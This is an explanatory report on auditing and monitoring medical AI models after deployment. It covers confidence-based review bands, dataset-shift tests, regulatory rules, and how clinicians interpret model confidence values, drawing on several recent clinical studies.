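A department with review bands already has radiologists' answers for its low-confidence cases, and it may be tempted to use them as its audit. Suppose 10% of cases go to review, where the model is right 70% of the time, and the hospital releases the other 90%, where the model is right 96% of the time. Overall accuracy is

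0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.934

Measuring accuracy only on the reviewed cases gives 70%, and it would still give 70% if accuracy on the released cases fell to 90%, bringing overall accuracy down to 88%.

As with CoDoC, the hospital also needs labels for a random sample of released cases, and it must weight each band by its share of all cases. In four weeks, the effusion hospital takes 1,600 X-rays and reviews 160. If it also labels 250 of the released ones, it should find about 112 correct predictions among the reviewed X-rays and 240 among the labelled released ones. Pooling them gives 352/410, or 86%. This is more than seven points too low because reviewed cases are overrepresented. Weighting gives the correct 93.4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.3 points either way.

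The hospital should also test the released band separately, because its errors would otherwise go unseen. About 190 labelled cases are enough to detect a fall from 96% to 92% with 80% power. If patients often have several X-rays, the hospital should sample patients instead of images, because errors on one patient's images are likely to be related.

*Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* (Lundström and Lindvall, 2022) lists three options for such spot checks: random selection, selection weighted towards riskier cases, and ad hoc reports of suspected problems. It also suggests logging every case in which a clinician overrules the AI. These logs take almost no effort to keep and can show that something has changed, but they have the same bias, because clinicians can't overrule a prediction they never look at.

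Dolin and colleagues suggest using scarce labels on the cases where the model is least certain, since it often does worst there. This finds errors efficiently, but the hospital learns little about the errors the model makes with high confidence. An audit needs some labels from every confidence band, and the hospital has to know each case's chance of selection to weight the results.

### Tests on images and outputs

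Between audits, the hospital can test whether its new images differ from those of the reference period. A two-sample test measures the difference between two sets of data and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for a single number, such as p. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With 2,000 reference images and 400 new ones, a gap above about 0.074 is significant at the 5% level. If 60% of the reference images had p below 0.10 and only 50% of this week's do, the gap is at least 0.10 and the test raises an alarm.

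An X-ray has too many pixels to compare one by one, so analysts first use a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each image into a short list of features. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares how similar the images are within and between the two groups:

MMD² = average similarity within reference + average similarity within new − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If both groups come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. The software shuffles the images between the groups many times to estimate how large the result can be by chance.

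A domain classifier is a program trained to tell reference images from new ones. If it does no better than chance on images it was not trained on, half from each group, it has found no difference between the groups. The drawback is that the hospital has to train a new classifier for each batch.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, by a team at Imperial College London, compares tests on model outputs with MMD tests on image features. The team resampled real images to change the prevalence, the scanner or the share of women. Output tests were better at detecting prevalence shift, but feature tests were better at detecting the other changes, especially with encoders trained on images without diagnostic labels. In mammograms from 250 examinations, the output test detected 25% of scanner shifts, while every feature test detected at least 80%,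 except one that used an untrained encoder.

With 1,000 images, a combined test detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time, and its false-alarm rate was close to 5% on most datasets. At that rate, a weekly test would raise two or three false alarms a year. The detection rates count any detected change, whether or not it affects accuracy.

### Identifying the kind of shift

The Imperial team's method goes on to identify the cause of a detected shift, still without labels:

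1. Estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs.
2. Resample the reference images to match that prevalence.
3. Compare image features again. If the difference has gone, call it prevalence shift.
4. If it remains, compare the outputs. If these differed before the resampling but no longer do, call it a mixture of prevalence and covariate shift. Otherwise, call it covariate shift.

On the heart-failure ward, for example, the prevalence of effusions is 40% instead of 20%. Once the reference set also contains 40% effusions, the two groups should look alike. If the hospital had also bought a new scanner, the features would still differ.

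The method correctly identified prevalence shift in an average of 85% of trials with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It identified scanner changes in 89% of trials with 500 images, or 250 mammography examinations. Mixed shifts were harder to identify. The method was correct in 85% of trials with 1,000 images, but in only 77% when scanner and prevalence changed together in one chest X-ray collection. The effusion hospital would collect 500 images in about nine days.

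Identifying the type of shift matters because the wrong correction can make predictions less accurate. Suppose a new scanner makes images hazier, and the hospital mistakes the higher scores for a rise in prevalence from 20% to 40%. It then applies the prevalence correction, which gives a patient whose correct probability is 8% a probability of 19%. But the method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, since both are covariate shift, and it doesn't cover concept shift.

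### What to do after an alarm

The University of Michigan had to respond to such a change in April 2020. Its hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, made by a large supplier of electronic health records. Between three and four weeks after the first COVID-19 hospitalisation there, the university paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it.

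Part of that rise came from a change in case mix. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so there were 35% fewer patients and those who remained were sicker. If the number of alerts had stayed the same, the share would still have risen to 14%. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%.

A simple chart could have shown the change earlier. In the pooled figures, the share of patients with alerts crossed a three-sigma limit, calculated from the previous nine weeks, in the week that began seven days after the first case. The chart would not have shown whether the alerts were correct, and Wong and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy either. Pausing the alerts didn't require knowing this, because even correct alerts can overwhelm staff.

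*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluates the updated model on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. It reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, but also a low positive predictive value and many alerts. It recommends that each institution validate the model on its own patients.

A hospital can prepare its response in advance. Suppose the effusion classifier's weekly mean confidence falls from 0.91 to 0.88.

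1. **Check the data feed.** Staff look for missing or duplicated images, new software versions and changed image settings. They also run a fixed set of stored X-rays through the system. If the same files no longer give the same p, the cause is in the software.
2. **Compare the case mix.** Suppose bedside X-rays have a mean confidence of 0.85 and all others 0.925. If the bedside share rises from 20% to 40%, the expected mean falls to 0.895, which explains half of the drop.
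3. **Audit labels.** Staff label a random sample from each band, with extra cases from any scanner or ward where the change is largest.

The audit may take weeks, so the hospital can widen its review band in the meantime. In the example week, raising the limit for a full reading from 0.70 to 0.80 would have added 20 readings and found six more errors. The long-term fix depends on what the audit finds.

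| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| More low-confidence cases, but the same accuracy in each band | Add reading time and keep the model as it is |
| Disease is more common, but patients otherwise look the same | Correct p for the new prevalence |
| Scores rank patients well but are too high or too low | Move the thresholds, or recalibrate with local labels |
| Scores no longer separate diseased from healthy patients | Read every case in full or withdraw the model |
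| The definition of disease has changed | Relabel and retrain, or withdraw the model |

After recalibrating, the hospital should test the model on labelled cases that it didn't use for the recalibration. For a commercial model, the manufacturer usually decides on such changes.

### AEGIS, a proposed decision scheme

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, propose fixed rules for manufacturers who retrain a model as new data arrive. At each round, the software separately determines whether the new version is fit to deploy and whether the version in use is still safe. The main rules in their test on sepsis prediction were:

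| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject the new version | sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Send it for clinical review | sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below a fixed reference |
| Approve it with closer monitoring | drift score from 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Approve it | none of the above |
| Raise an alarm about the version in use | performance below a minimum or well below its earlier level, or a drift score above 0.90 |

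The separate alarm is the most useful part of the design because it shows when the new version has failed and the old one also has problems, so going back to the old version won't help. The rules for the new version are less consistent. A drift score of 0.41 led to closer monitoring, but a score of 1.00 led to plain approval, with an alarm only about the version in use.

Afdideh and colleagues designed several of the sepsis rounds to trigger particular decisions, so those rounds test the decision logic, not whether the system can detect real problems. They tested detection separately by comparing patients from two hospitals. The drift score comes from KS tests on 34 patient measurements, and the published values match the share of measurements that differ significantly. In batches of 100 patients, the score perfectly separated the two hospitals' batches but never reached 0.30. It reached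 0.30 in 11% of batches of 200 and in all batches of 500. Larger samples make smaller differences significant, so the average score rose from 0.04 with 25 patients to 0.54 with 1,000, even though the difference between the hospitals was the same. A threshold of 0.30 therefore has a fixed meaning only if the batch size is also fixed.

The second test, on brain-tumour outlines in MRI scans, shows why Dolin and colleagues ask for stated error rates. AEGIS rejected any new version that scored below the last approved one on a fixed test set. One version failed because its average overlap score was 0.723, against 0.742 for the approved version, although scores varied widely between patients (standard deviation about 0.31). With a tolerance just above 0.019, that version and the four after it would have passed. AEGIS can use confidence intervals instead of fixed limits, which would account for this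 variation.

Afdideh and colleagues call all their thresholds illustrative and did not test the scheme in live clinical use. The drift score covers only covariate shift. The performance checks could detect some effects of concept shift, but they need reliable expert labels for every new batch.

### Rules on monitoring after deployment

Dolin and colleagues say that their approach fits the FDA's guidelines for software used as a medical device, which emphasise statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. The FDA has been slower to say how manufacturers should do this monitoring. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), it asked which measures people use after deployment, what triggers a closer evaluation and how they respond to a decline in performance. The FDA states that the request is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations. The comment period closed on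 1 December 2025.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifecycle addresses monitoring after deployment. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency's device centre planned to issue a final version, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's guidance topics for the 2027 fiscal year. An August 2026 discussion paper covers the monitoring of generative AI devices, but it sets no expectations either, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

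The FDA has finished its guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission. This could shorten the wait for a recalibrated model after a failed audit. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the recommendations, published in August 2025, as nonbinding.

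The main law in the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation, is binding and requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. Once the AI Act's additional duties for high-risk systems apply, manufacturers will have to meet both laws. According to Afdideh and colleagues, the AI Act calls for continuous monitoring and documented control of changes. It also exempts some changes from a new assessment if the manufacturer has described them in advance, but the EU has no full equivalent of the FDA's change control plans.

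Systems for reporting individual incidents are a poor substitute for audits. Afdideh and colleagues cite a study of 943 reports on AI devices in the FDA's adverse event database, which found that the system can't capture covariate or concept shift because neither counts as an adverse event. They also note that neither US nor EU rules specify which measures should trigger an update or how much decline is unacceptable. Manufacturers and hospitals have to choose the size of the audit, the tolerated decline and the false-alarm rate themselves.

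## Whether low-confidence bands catch the errors

A review band is useful if it holds many of the model's errors and few of its correct predictions. To judge a band, a hospital needs to know the share of all cases it holds, the share of all errors it holds, and the number of errors among the cases the hospital releases. In the example week, a band for every effusion prediction below 0.80 holds 60 images (15%) and 24 of the 50 errors (48%), and the hospital releases the other 26 errors. Sixty images picked at random would hold seven or eight errors on average.

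Studies often report accuracy among the released cases instead. That figure depends heavily on how accurate the model was to begin with, so it says little about the band. The share of errors caught is

share of cases reviewed × (error rate in the band / error rate overall)

For the example week, the share of errors in the low-confidence band is 0.15 × (0.40 / 0.125) = 0.48. If the band's error rate is no higher than the overall rate, reviewing the band is expected to find no more errors than reviewing a random sample of the same size.

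### Predicted long stays in intensive care

Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) give unusually complete counts in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*. Their main model uses data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay will exceed 72 hours. They trained it on 4,000 patients from a Boston hospital and tested it on 1,000 others. It made 222 errors on the test patients.

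The release rule adds two scores to confidence, one for the quality of the model's explanation and one for its agreement with clinical guidelines. These two scores hardly varied between patients, so the rule worked like a confidence cut-off of about 0.71. It sent 235 predictions to review.

| How the 235 cases were chosen | Errors in review | Errors released |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 81 (36%) | 141 |
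| Confidence alone | 82 (37%) | 140 |
| At random | 52 (23%) | 170 |

Selecting cases by confidence sent reviewers 30 more errors than selecting them at random, but nearly two-thirds of the errors still went unreviewed. If reviewers corrected 80% of the errors they saw, 156 of the original 222 would remain with selection by confidence alone, compared with 180 with random selection.

Poor calibration doesn't explain this result, because the model's ECE was only 0.029. Mean confidence among the 765 released predictions was 0.82, so the hospital could have estimated before seeing any outcomes that about 138 of them (765 × 0.18) would be wrong, close to the actual 141.

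Yu and colleagues call these confident errors, but many came from predictions with only moderate confidence. For example, the model predicted a short stay for a 77-year-old with normal vital signs and kidney function, with a confidence of 0.78. More than one in five predictions at that confidence can be expected to be wrong. A hospital that finds this unacceptable needs a higher cut-off, which puts more patients in the low-confidence band. In a separate analysis of the same task by Yu and colleagues, a cut-off of 0.81 put about 78% of the errors in the band, but also 63% of the patients.

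### Missed haemorrhages in Würzburg

Low confidence can also be a strong sign of error but apply to few cases. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) tested a Siemens prototype on 2,960 head CT scans from the University Hospital of Würzburg. The program labels each scan positive or negative for bleeding, with a confidence from 50% to 100%. Radiologists would look at the positive scans anyway, and Tombach and colleagues propose a confidence cut-off of 60% for choosing which negative scans to check as well. This would add 73 scans (2.5% of the total).

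The paper's error counts are inconsistent. Its main table lists 294 detected haemorrhages and 20 missed ones. According to the text, the cut-off raised the number detected by 7, to 299, and lowered the number missed by 3, to 16. This implies starting counts of 292 and 19, which match the sensitivity in the abstract (93.9%) but not the one in the table (93.6%). The two changes should also be equal, because each missed haemorrhage that review finds moves from one count to the other.

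The cut-off therefore caught between 3 and 7 of about 20 missed haemorrhages, or 15% to 37%. Radiologists would find one missed haemorrhage for every 10 to 24 extra scans they read, compared with one in 128 if they checked negative scans at random. The extra reading is probably worth the effort. But at least 12 missed haemorrhages had a confidence above 60% and would not have been sent for review. Stanford's five-network monitor similarly gave no warning for most missed haemorrhages.

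If we count false alarms as errors too, the scans that radiologists would see contain 86% to 89% of all errors, because every false alarm is a positive scan and so goes to a radiologist. This figure is therefore almost no evidence of how well the confidence score finds errors. Tombach and colleagues also report a rise in AUC from 0.797 to 0.865, but the second value appears to cover only scans above the cut-off, so it doesn't measure the benefit of reviewing the rest.

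The number of missed haemorrhages is a minimum. A second radiologist re-read a scan only when the program and the original report disagreed, so any haemorrhage that both missed counts as a correct negative.

### Higher accuracy at lower coverage

CLL-TIM combines 28 algorithms to predict whether a patient newly diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a slow-growing blood cancer, will have a serious infection or need treatment within two years. Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model*, connected the model to a Danish health record system and checked its predictions for 1,099 patients from two hospitals.

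Only 25% of the predictions were high-confidence. Their Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.500, compared with 0.289 for all predictions, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Even so, about 66 of the 276 high-confidence predictions were wrong (48 false alarms and 18 missed events).

If the model predicts events roughly as often as they occur, an MCC of 0.289 corresponds to an accuracy of about 65%, or about 380 errors. On that estimate, the low-confidence group contained just over 80% of the errors but also 75% of the patients, so confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating errors from correct predictions.

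Low coverage matters less for trial recruitment than for clinical care. The early-treatment trial PreVent-ACaLL recruits patients whom CLL-TIM places at high risk with high confidence, and it can leave out everyone else. A clinic still has to decide how to care for the other 823 patients.

Prat, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) report the best separation in *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*. They showed 1,433 white-light photographs of the inside of the bladder to OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text. The model wrote its probabilities as part of its answer. Its overall accuracy was 86.7%.

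Prat and colleagues then chose two thresholds, assigning a penalty of 2 to a missed tumour, 1 to a false alarm and 0.15 to a review. If the probabilities were calibrated, the rule described earlier would classify images as benign below 0.15/2 = 0.075 and as malignant above 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, and send the rest to review. Using 287 labelled images, they searched for the best thresholds and chose 0.05 and 0.85. With these thresholds, the model classified 889 images without review, with an accuracy of 98.1%.

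The published percentages imply that the 544 images left for review included about 174 of the 191 errors. The strict lower threshold is especially effective against missed tumours, since only about 6 of 160 escaped review. But the model settled only 39% of the benign images, compared with about 75% of the tumour images. Tumours appeared in 64% of the photographs. If they appeared in 10%, as they might in a clinic, coverage would fall from 62% to about 43%, assuming the rates for each class stayed the same.

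For GPT-5-Nano, the smallest model in the study, the lowest-cost policy was to review every image. This result is useful because it shows that, at these costs, the hospital is better off without that model's answers, though Prat and colleagues describe it as a trivial solution.

A smaller study, *CogCBR* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), fits the same pattern. It used pressure-sensing insoles to distinguish 66 people with Parkinson's disease from 49 healthy people. The program kept 68.7% of its predictions, and its accuracy was 87.3% on those, compared with 80.0% on all of them. So 13 of its 23 errors were among the 36 people it would have referred to a specialist.

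The table compares the studies. Several counts were calculated from published percentages. The last column divides the share of errors caught by the share of cases reviewed, so choosing cases for review at random would score 1 on average.

| Task | Cases | Reviewed | Errors caught | Errors released | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long intensive-care stay | 1,000 | 24% | 36% | 141 | 1.6 |
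| Haemorrhage, negative scans only | 2,565 | 3% | 15–37% | 12–17 | 5–13 |
| Leukaemia complications | 1,099 | 75% | about 80% | 66 | 1.1 |
| Bladder tumour, GPT-5 | 1,433 | 38% | 91% | 17 | 2.4 |
| Bladder tumour, GPT-5-Mini | 1,433 | 16% | 59% | 66 | 3.7 |
| Parkinson's disease from gait | 115 | 31% | 57% | 10 | 1.8 |

A small band can more easily score high in the last column, because the first cases in the queue are usually the riskiest. A band that holds 75% of the cases can't score above 1.33 even if it catches every error. The column is therefore most useful for comparing models that send a similar share of cases to review.

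### Mammography screening

The largest body of evidence from routine care comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. In the trial, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

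The AI program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. This cut the reading workload by 44%.

The closest equivalent to a released error is an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was no worse than standard reading, and the results confirmed that it was no worse. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

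The cancers that screening missed in the AI group may also have been less dangerous. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI group had 21% fewer large tumours and 27% fewer interval cancers of types other than luminal A, the type that tends to have the best outlook.

MASAI routed mammograms by suspicion rather than confidence, but in screening both rules would send mostly the same women to a second reader. When p, here the probability of cancer, is below 0.5, the most suspicious mammogram is also the one with the least confident prediction. Only about 6 women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening finds, so a calibrated model would put nearly everyone below 0.5.

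The suspicion rule and the confidence rule differ only in how they rank the few mammograms with a high predicted probability of cancer, which the suspicion rule puts first for review and the confidence rule puts last. Screening programmes have good reason to review these first, because a positive result leads to further tests and possibly a biopsy.

Both rules give the least review to cancers the program misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* measured this in Norwegian data. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% of interval cancers would have had one reader instead of two. A newer version raised the share for cancers found at screening to 93.5%, but the share for interval cancers was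 almost unchanged, at 44.5%.

Review couldn't have caught all of those cancers, because many weren't visible yet. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers and found no sign of cancer in 19 (41%). The AI program marked the correct place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11 others, so a high score doesn't ensure that the second reader looks at the cancer.

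MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital can safely replace some double reading with single reading, but it did not test releasing results without review, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the program also gave radiologists decision support while they read, so some of the extra cancers may have been detected because of that support rather than the routing.

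Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered more than 460,000 women in the national programme. Its software labelled the least suspicious mammograms as normal and warned radiologists when they dismissed a highly suspicious one. The European position paper cites an 18% higher detection rate with AI support and a 20% higher positive predictive value among women recalled for further tests. PRAIM didn't randomise women, so differences between the groups could explain part of these increases. Radiologists still read the mammograms the software labelled as normal.

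### Cut-offs chosen on the test cases

Several of these results may be too optimistic because the studies chose and tested the cut-off on the same cases. Tombach and colleagues tried ten cut-offs on the 2,960 scans and reported the one that worked best. With so few missed haemorrhages, chance strongly affects which cut-off looks best. If the chosen cut-off caught 5 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would be about 9% to 49%, even without accounting for its selection as the best of ten.

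In the bladder study, the 287 images used to choose the thresholds seem to be among the 1,433 in the final results. All the images came from a public collection covering only 23 patients, and photographs of the same bladder can look alike. Prat and colleagues calculated their accuracy interval (97.0% to 98.8%) as if every photograph were independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

This objection applies less to the main result from Agius and colleagues, which is a fair test because they kept the cut-offs from the original CLL-TIM study. They also tried raising the limit for a high-confidence, high-risk prediction from 0.58 to 0.65. False alarms fell from 48 to 24, but correctly identified high-risk patients fell from 67 to 39. They say the new limit needs testing on other patients.

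Defenders of review bands can answer the objection with a formal test. Yu and colleagues randomly split their 1,000 test patients in half, chose a confidence cut-off on one half and checked it on the other. They repeated this 1,000 times. As in conformal triage, they accepted a cut-off only if they were 95% certain that it kept the error rate among released predictions within a set limit, and they corrected for testing 26 cut-offs. The error rate stayed within the limit in more than 99% of the splits.

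This procedure greatly reduced coverage. With an error limit of 20%, it released an average of 15% of the long-stay predictions, and none in half of the splits. The original rule had released 77% with an error rate of 18.4%, which is also below the limit. But each calibration half would contain only about 380 such predictions, too few to show reliably that the true error rate is below 20%. A hospital with more labelled cases could release more predictions.

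For deaths in hospital, the same procedure released 86% to 97% of predictions with an error limit of 10%. This result is less impressive than it looks because only 9% to 11% of these patients died. A program that predicted survival for everyone would meet or nearly meet that limit while missing every death. The hospital therefore needs separate limits for missed deaths and false alarms.

### The same cut-off at another hospital

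A cut-off that works in a fair test at one hospital can perform differently at another. Yu and colleagues trained models on Boston patients to predict death in hospital, then applied them to 5,000 patients from about 200 other US hospitals. For two of the three kinds of model, the confidence cut-off stayed almost the same. The last column shows the share of errors caught, calculated from the published error rates.

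| Model | Tested on | Cut-off | Reviewed | Error rate, released | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Boston | 0.81 | 15% | 5.7% | 49% |
| Logistic regression | other hospitals | 0.81 | 9% | 6.1% | 38% |
| Gradient boosting | Boston | 0.74 | 11% | 5.5% | 44% |
| Gradient boosting | other hospitals | 0.74 | 20% | 5.4% | 62% |

The error rate among released predictions hardly changed, which supports the use of confidence scores. But the number of reviews fell by more than a third with one model and nearly doubled with the other, so a department that planned its staffing from the Boston figures would have been wrong with either model.

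The third model, a neural network, did much worse. At the other hospitals, only 2.4% of its predictions went to review, and these included about 12% of its errors. The release rule was part of the cause. When the explanation score rose, the rule lowered the confidence cut-off from 0.77 to 0.70, although nobody had decided to accept more risk.

CLL-TIM shows how missing data can affect a confidence band. Two of the model's most important inputs, disease stage and a genetic marker, were available for every patient in its original test group. In the Danish record system, 72% of patients had no usable record of stage and 91% had none of the marker. The model's confidence was lower to some extent when data were missing, since 83% of predictions were high-confidence when both inputs were present, compared with 25% overall.

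Although CLL-TIM's confidence dropped after deployment, some of the added errors remained in the high-confidence group. With the same cut-off, its high-confidence predictions of high risk were right 72% of the time in the original test and 58% of the time after deployment. The hospitals then began recording the two inputs in a form the model can read. This is often a better remedy than a new cut-off because it gives the model the information it lacks.

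Supporters of confidence bands accept that cut-offs need local testing, and Tombach and colleagues say this about their own.

### Unequal protection across patient groups

A band that works well on average can still miss errors in some groups of patients. Suppose 100 of the 400 patients in the example week belong to a group that was rare in the training data, and the model tends to be highly confident when it is wrong about them. The hospital reviews the 60 images with the lowest confidence scores, as before, so it tends to miss the errors in this group.

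| Patients | Images | Error rate before review | Reviewed | Errors caught | Error rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common group | 300 | 8.3% | 45 | 21 of 25 | 1.6% |
| Rare group | 100 | 25.0% | 15 | 3 of 25 | 25.9% |
| All | 400 | 12.5% | 60 | 24 of 50 | 7.6% |

Clinicians reviewed 15% of the images in each group, and the overall error rate among released images fell by more than a third. Nearly all of that reduction came from the common group. In the rare group, released predictions were slightly less accurate than the group's predictions overall, because high-confidence predictions were wrong more often than low-confidence ones.

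A model that relies on a misleading cue can make errors with high confidence. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five image and text datasets, including chest X-rays labelled for pleural effusion. Effusions often appeared with a support device, such as a tube, so a model could learn to look for the device and be confidently wrong about patients who had an effusion but no device. Jones and colleagues found that releasing only confident predictions raised average accuracy but often widened the accuracy gap between groups, and sometimes lowered accuracy for the worst-off group.

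They trained models to reach similar accuracy in every group before applying a confidence cut-off, and selection then improved accuracy for each group. A hospital that buys a finished product can't change how the model was trained, but it can calculate the three numbers separately for each group. If released errors are too common in one group, a higher cut-off for that group may be enough. It wouldn't be enough for the rare group in the table, where confidence ranks the images in the wrong order. The hospital would have to review every patient in that group until it has a better model.

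Small groups make this hard to check. With only 25 errors in the rare group, the hospital needs several weeks of labelled images to tell a catch rate of 12% from one of 25%. Groups can also differ in coverage instead of accuracy. Leukaemia patients whose stage and genetic marker were missing from the Danish record system were much less likely to get a high-confidence prediction from CLL-TIM, so a clinic that used the model to save time would save less time on these patients. This is safer than a difference in accuracy, provided that the clinic has enough staff to review the patients who don't get a high-confidence prediction.

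## How clinicians read a confidence value

A review band corrects an error only if the reviewing clinician changes the model's answer. In the example week, a radiologist reviews the 60 least confident effusion predictions, 24 of which are wrong. The radiologist may see the model's prediction and its confidence, and either could affect the reading. Most of the calculations so far don't account for this possible effect.

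### What "92% confident" can mean

For Monday's image, with p = 0.08, the screen might show "No effusion, 92% confident". A clinician could read the 92% in at least four ways.

| Reading | Correct? |
|---|---|
| This patient has a 92% chance of an effusion | No, the chance is 8% |
| This prediction has a 92% chance of being right | Yes, if the model is calibrated for patients like this one |
| The model is right 92% of the time | No, its accuracy in the example week was 87.5% |
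| The finding is pronounced | No, p measures how likely an effusion is, not its size |

Clinicians can easily mistake confidence for the chance of disease, because the two are the same when the prediction is positive. A clinician used to seeing "Effusion, 92%" may then misread "Effusion: negative (92%)" as a 92% chance of effusion. Confidence also does not measure severity. A small, sharply visible effusion can have p = 0.97, and a large one can have p = 0.60 if it looks like a collapsed lung. Clinicians may still read it as severity because large effusions are often easier to recognise and may get a higher p.

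Some systems use "confidence" for a different quantity. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) built a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely an input resembles the training data. They scaled it so that about 95% of familiar inputs would score 90 or more. Their lung-sound model was right on only 78.5% of familiar recordings, so a score of 92 meant the recording resembled the training data, not that the prediction had a 92% chance of being right.

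Plain frequencies avoid most of these misreadings. For Monday's image, the screen could show "Of 100 patients with this score, about 8 have an effusion". This also means the clinician doesn't have to convert confidence back into p.

It is unclear how often clinicians misread confidence values. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) notes in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that research on health professionals mostly measures whether they accept AI tools, not whether they understand the output.

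### When to follow the model

If the radiologist disagrees with the model and p is calibrated, Bayes' rule can be used to combine the radiologist's reading with p. For a radiologist with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a reading of "effusion" multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and a reading of "no effusion" multiplies them by 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105.

| Model's prediction | Radiologist's reading | Chance of effusion |
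|---|---|---|
| No effusion, 0.92 | effusion | 61% |
| No effusion, 0.97 | effusion | 36% |
| No effusion, 0.995 | effusion | 8% |
| Effusion, 0.97 | no effusion | 77% |

If a missed effusion is weighted 100 and a false alarm 10, as before, the hospital should treat a patient as positive when the chance of effusion is above 9%. A radiologist who sees an effusion should therefore overrule the model unless its confidence in "no effusion" is above about 0.994. A radiologist who sees no effusion should accept the model's positive prediction at 0.97 confidence, as in the earlier example, where the confidence was 0.60.

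The radiologist's reading adds less information than the table implies if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

Clinicians over-rely on a model when they give its answer more weight than such a calculation would, and under-rely when they give it less. A clinician can reasonably agree with a prediction that turns out to be wrong. If the model reports no effusion with a confidence of 0.97 and the radiologist also sees none, accepting the answer is reasonable, although a few such patients will have one.

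### Clinicians shown a confidence value

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then with only a suggested class from a model that was 81% accurate. Later stages added the model's probability for each class, then markings of the suspected tumour. Each stage had ten images.

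Compared with showing the suggestion alone, adding a top probability below 90% lowered trust by 0.16 points and agreement by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. The clinicians also spent longer on these images. Adding a probability of 90% or more had no significant effect on trust, agreement or time, although the abstract says that high confidence "substantially increased trust".

Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence reduced accuracy through over-reliance, but the published figures look wrong. They report a fall of 1.5 percentage points at high confidence as significant (p = 0.020) and a fall of 8.7 points at low confidence as not significant (p = 0.675). For both to hold, one standard error would have to be about 30 times the other. If the two falls were swapped by mistake, the standard errors would be nearly equal, as they are for trust, agreement and time. Accuracy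 at high confidence would then have fallen by 8.7 points, much more than the reported 1.5.

That would still be weak evidence of over-reliance. Every clinician went through the stages in the same order, so practice, fatigue or harder images in the later stages could also have changed accuracy.

In a crossover test reported in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 evaluations of outlines that a program had drawn on MRI scans. With uncertainty information, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Residents' trust rose most, from 2.8 to 3.7. Uncertainty information about an outline can show the reader which part of an image is doubtful, whereas a single low percentage only gives a reason to doubt the whole answer. This may explain the shorter review time. Neither trust nor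 speed shows whether the physicians caught faulty outlines.

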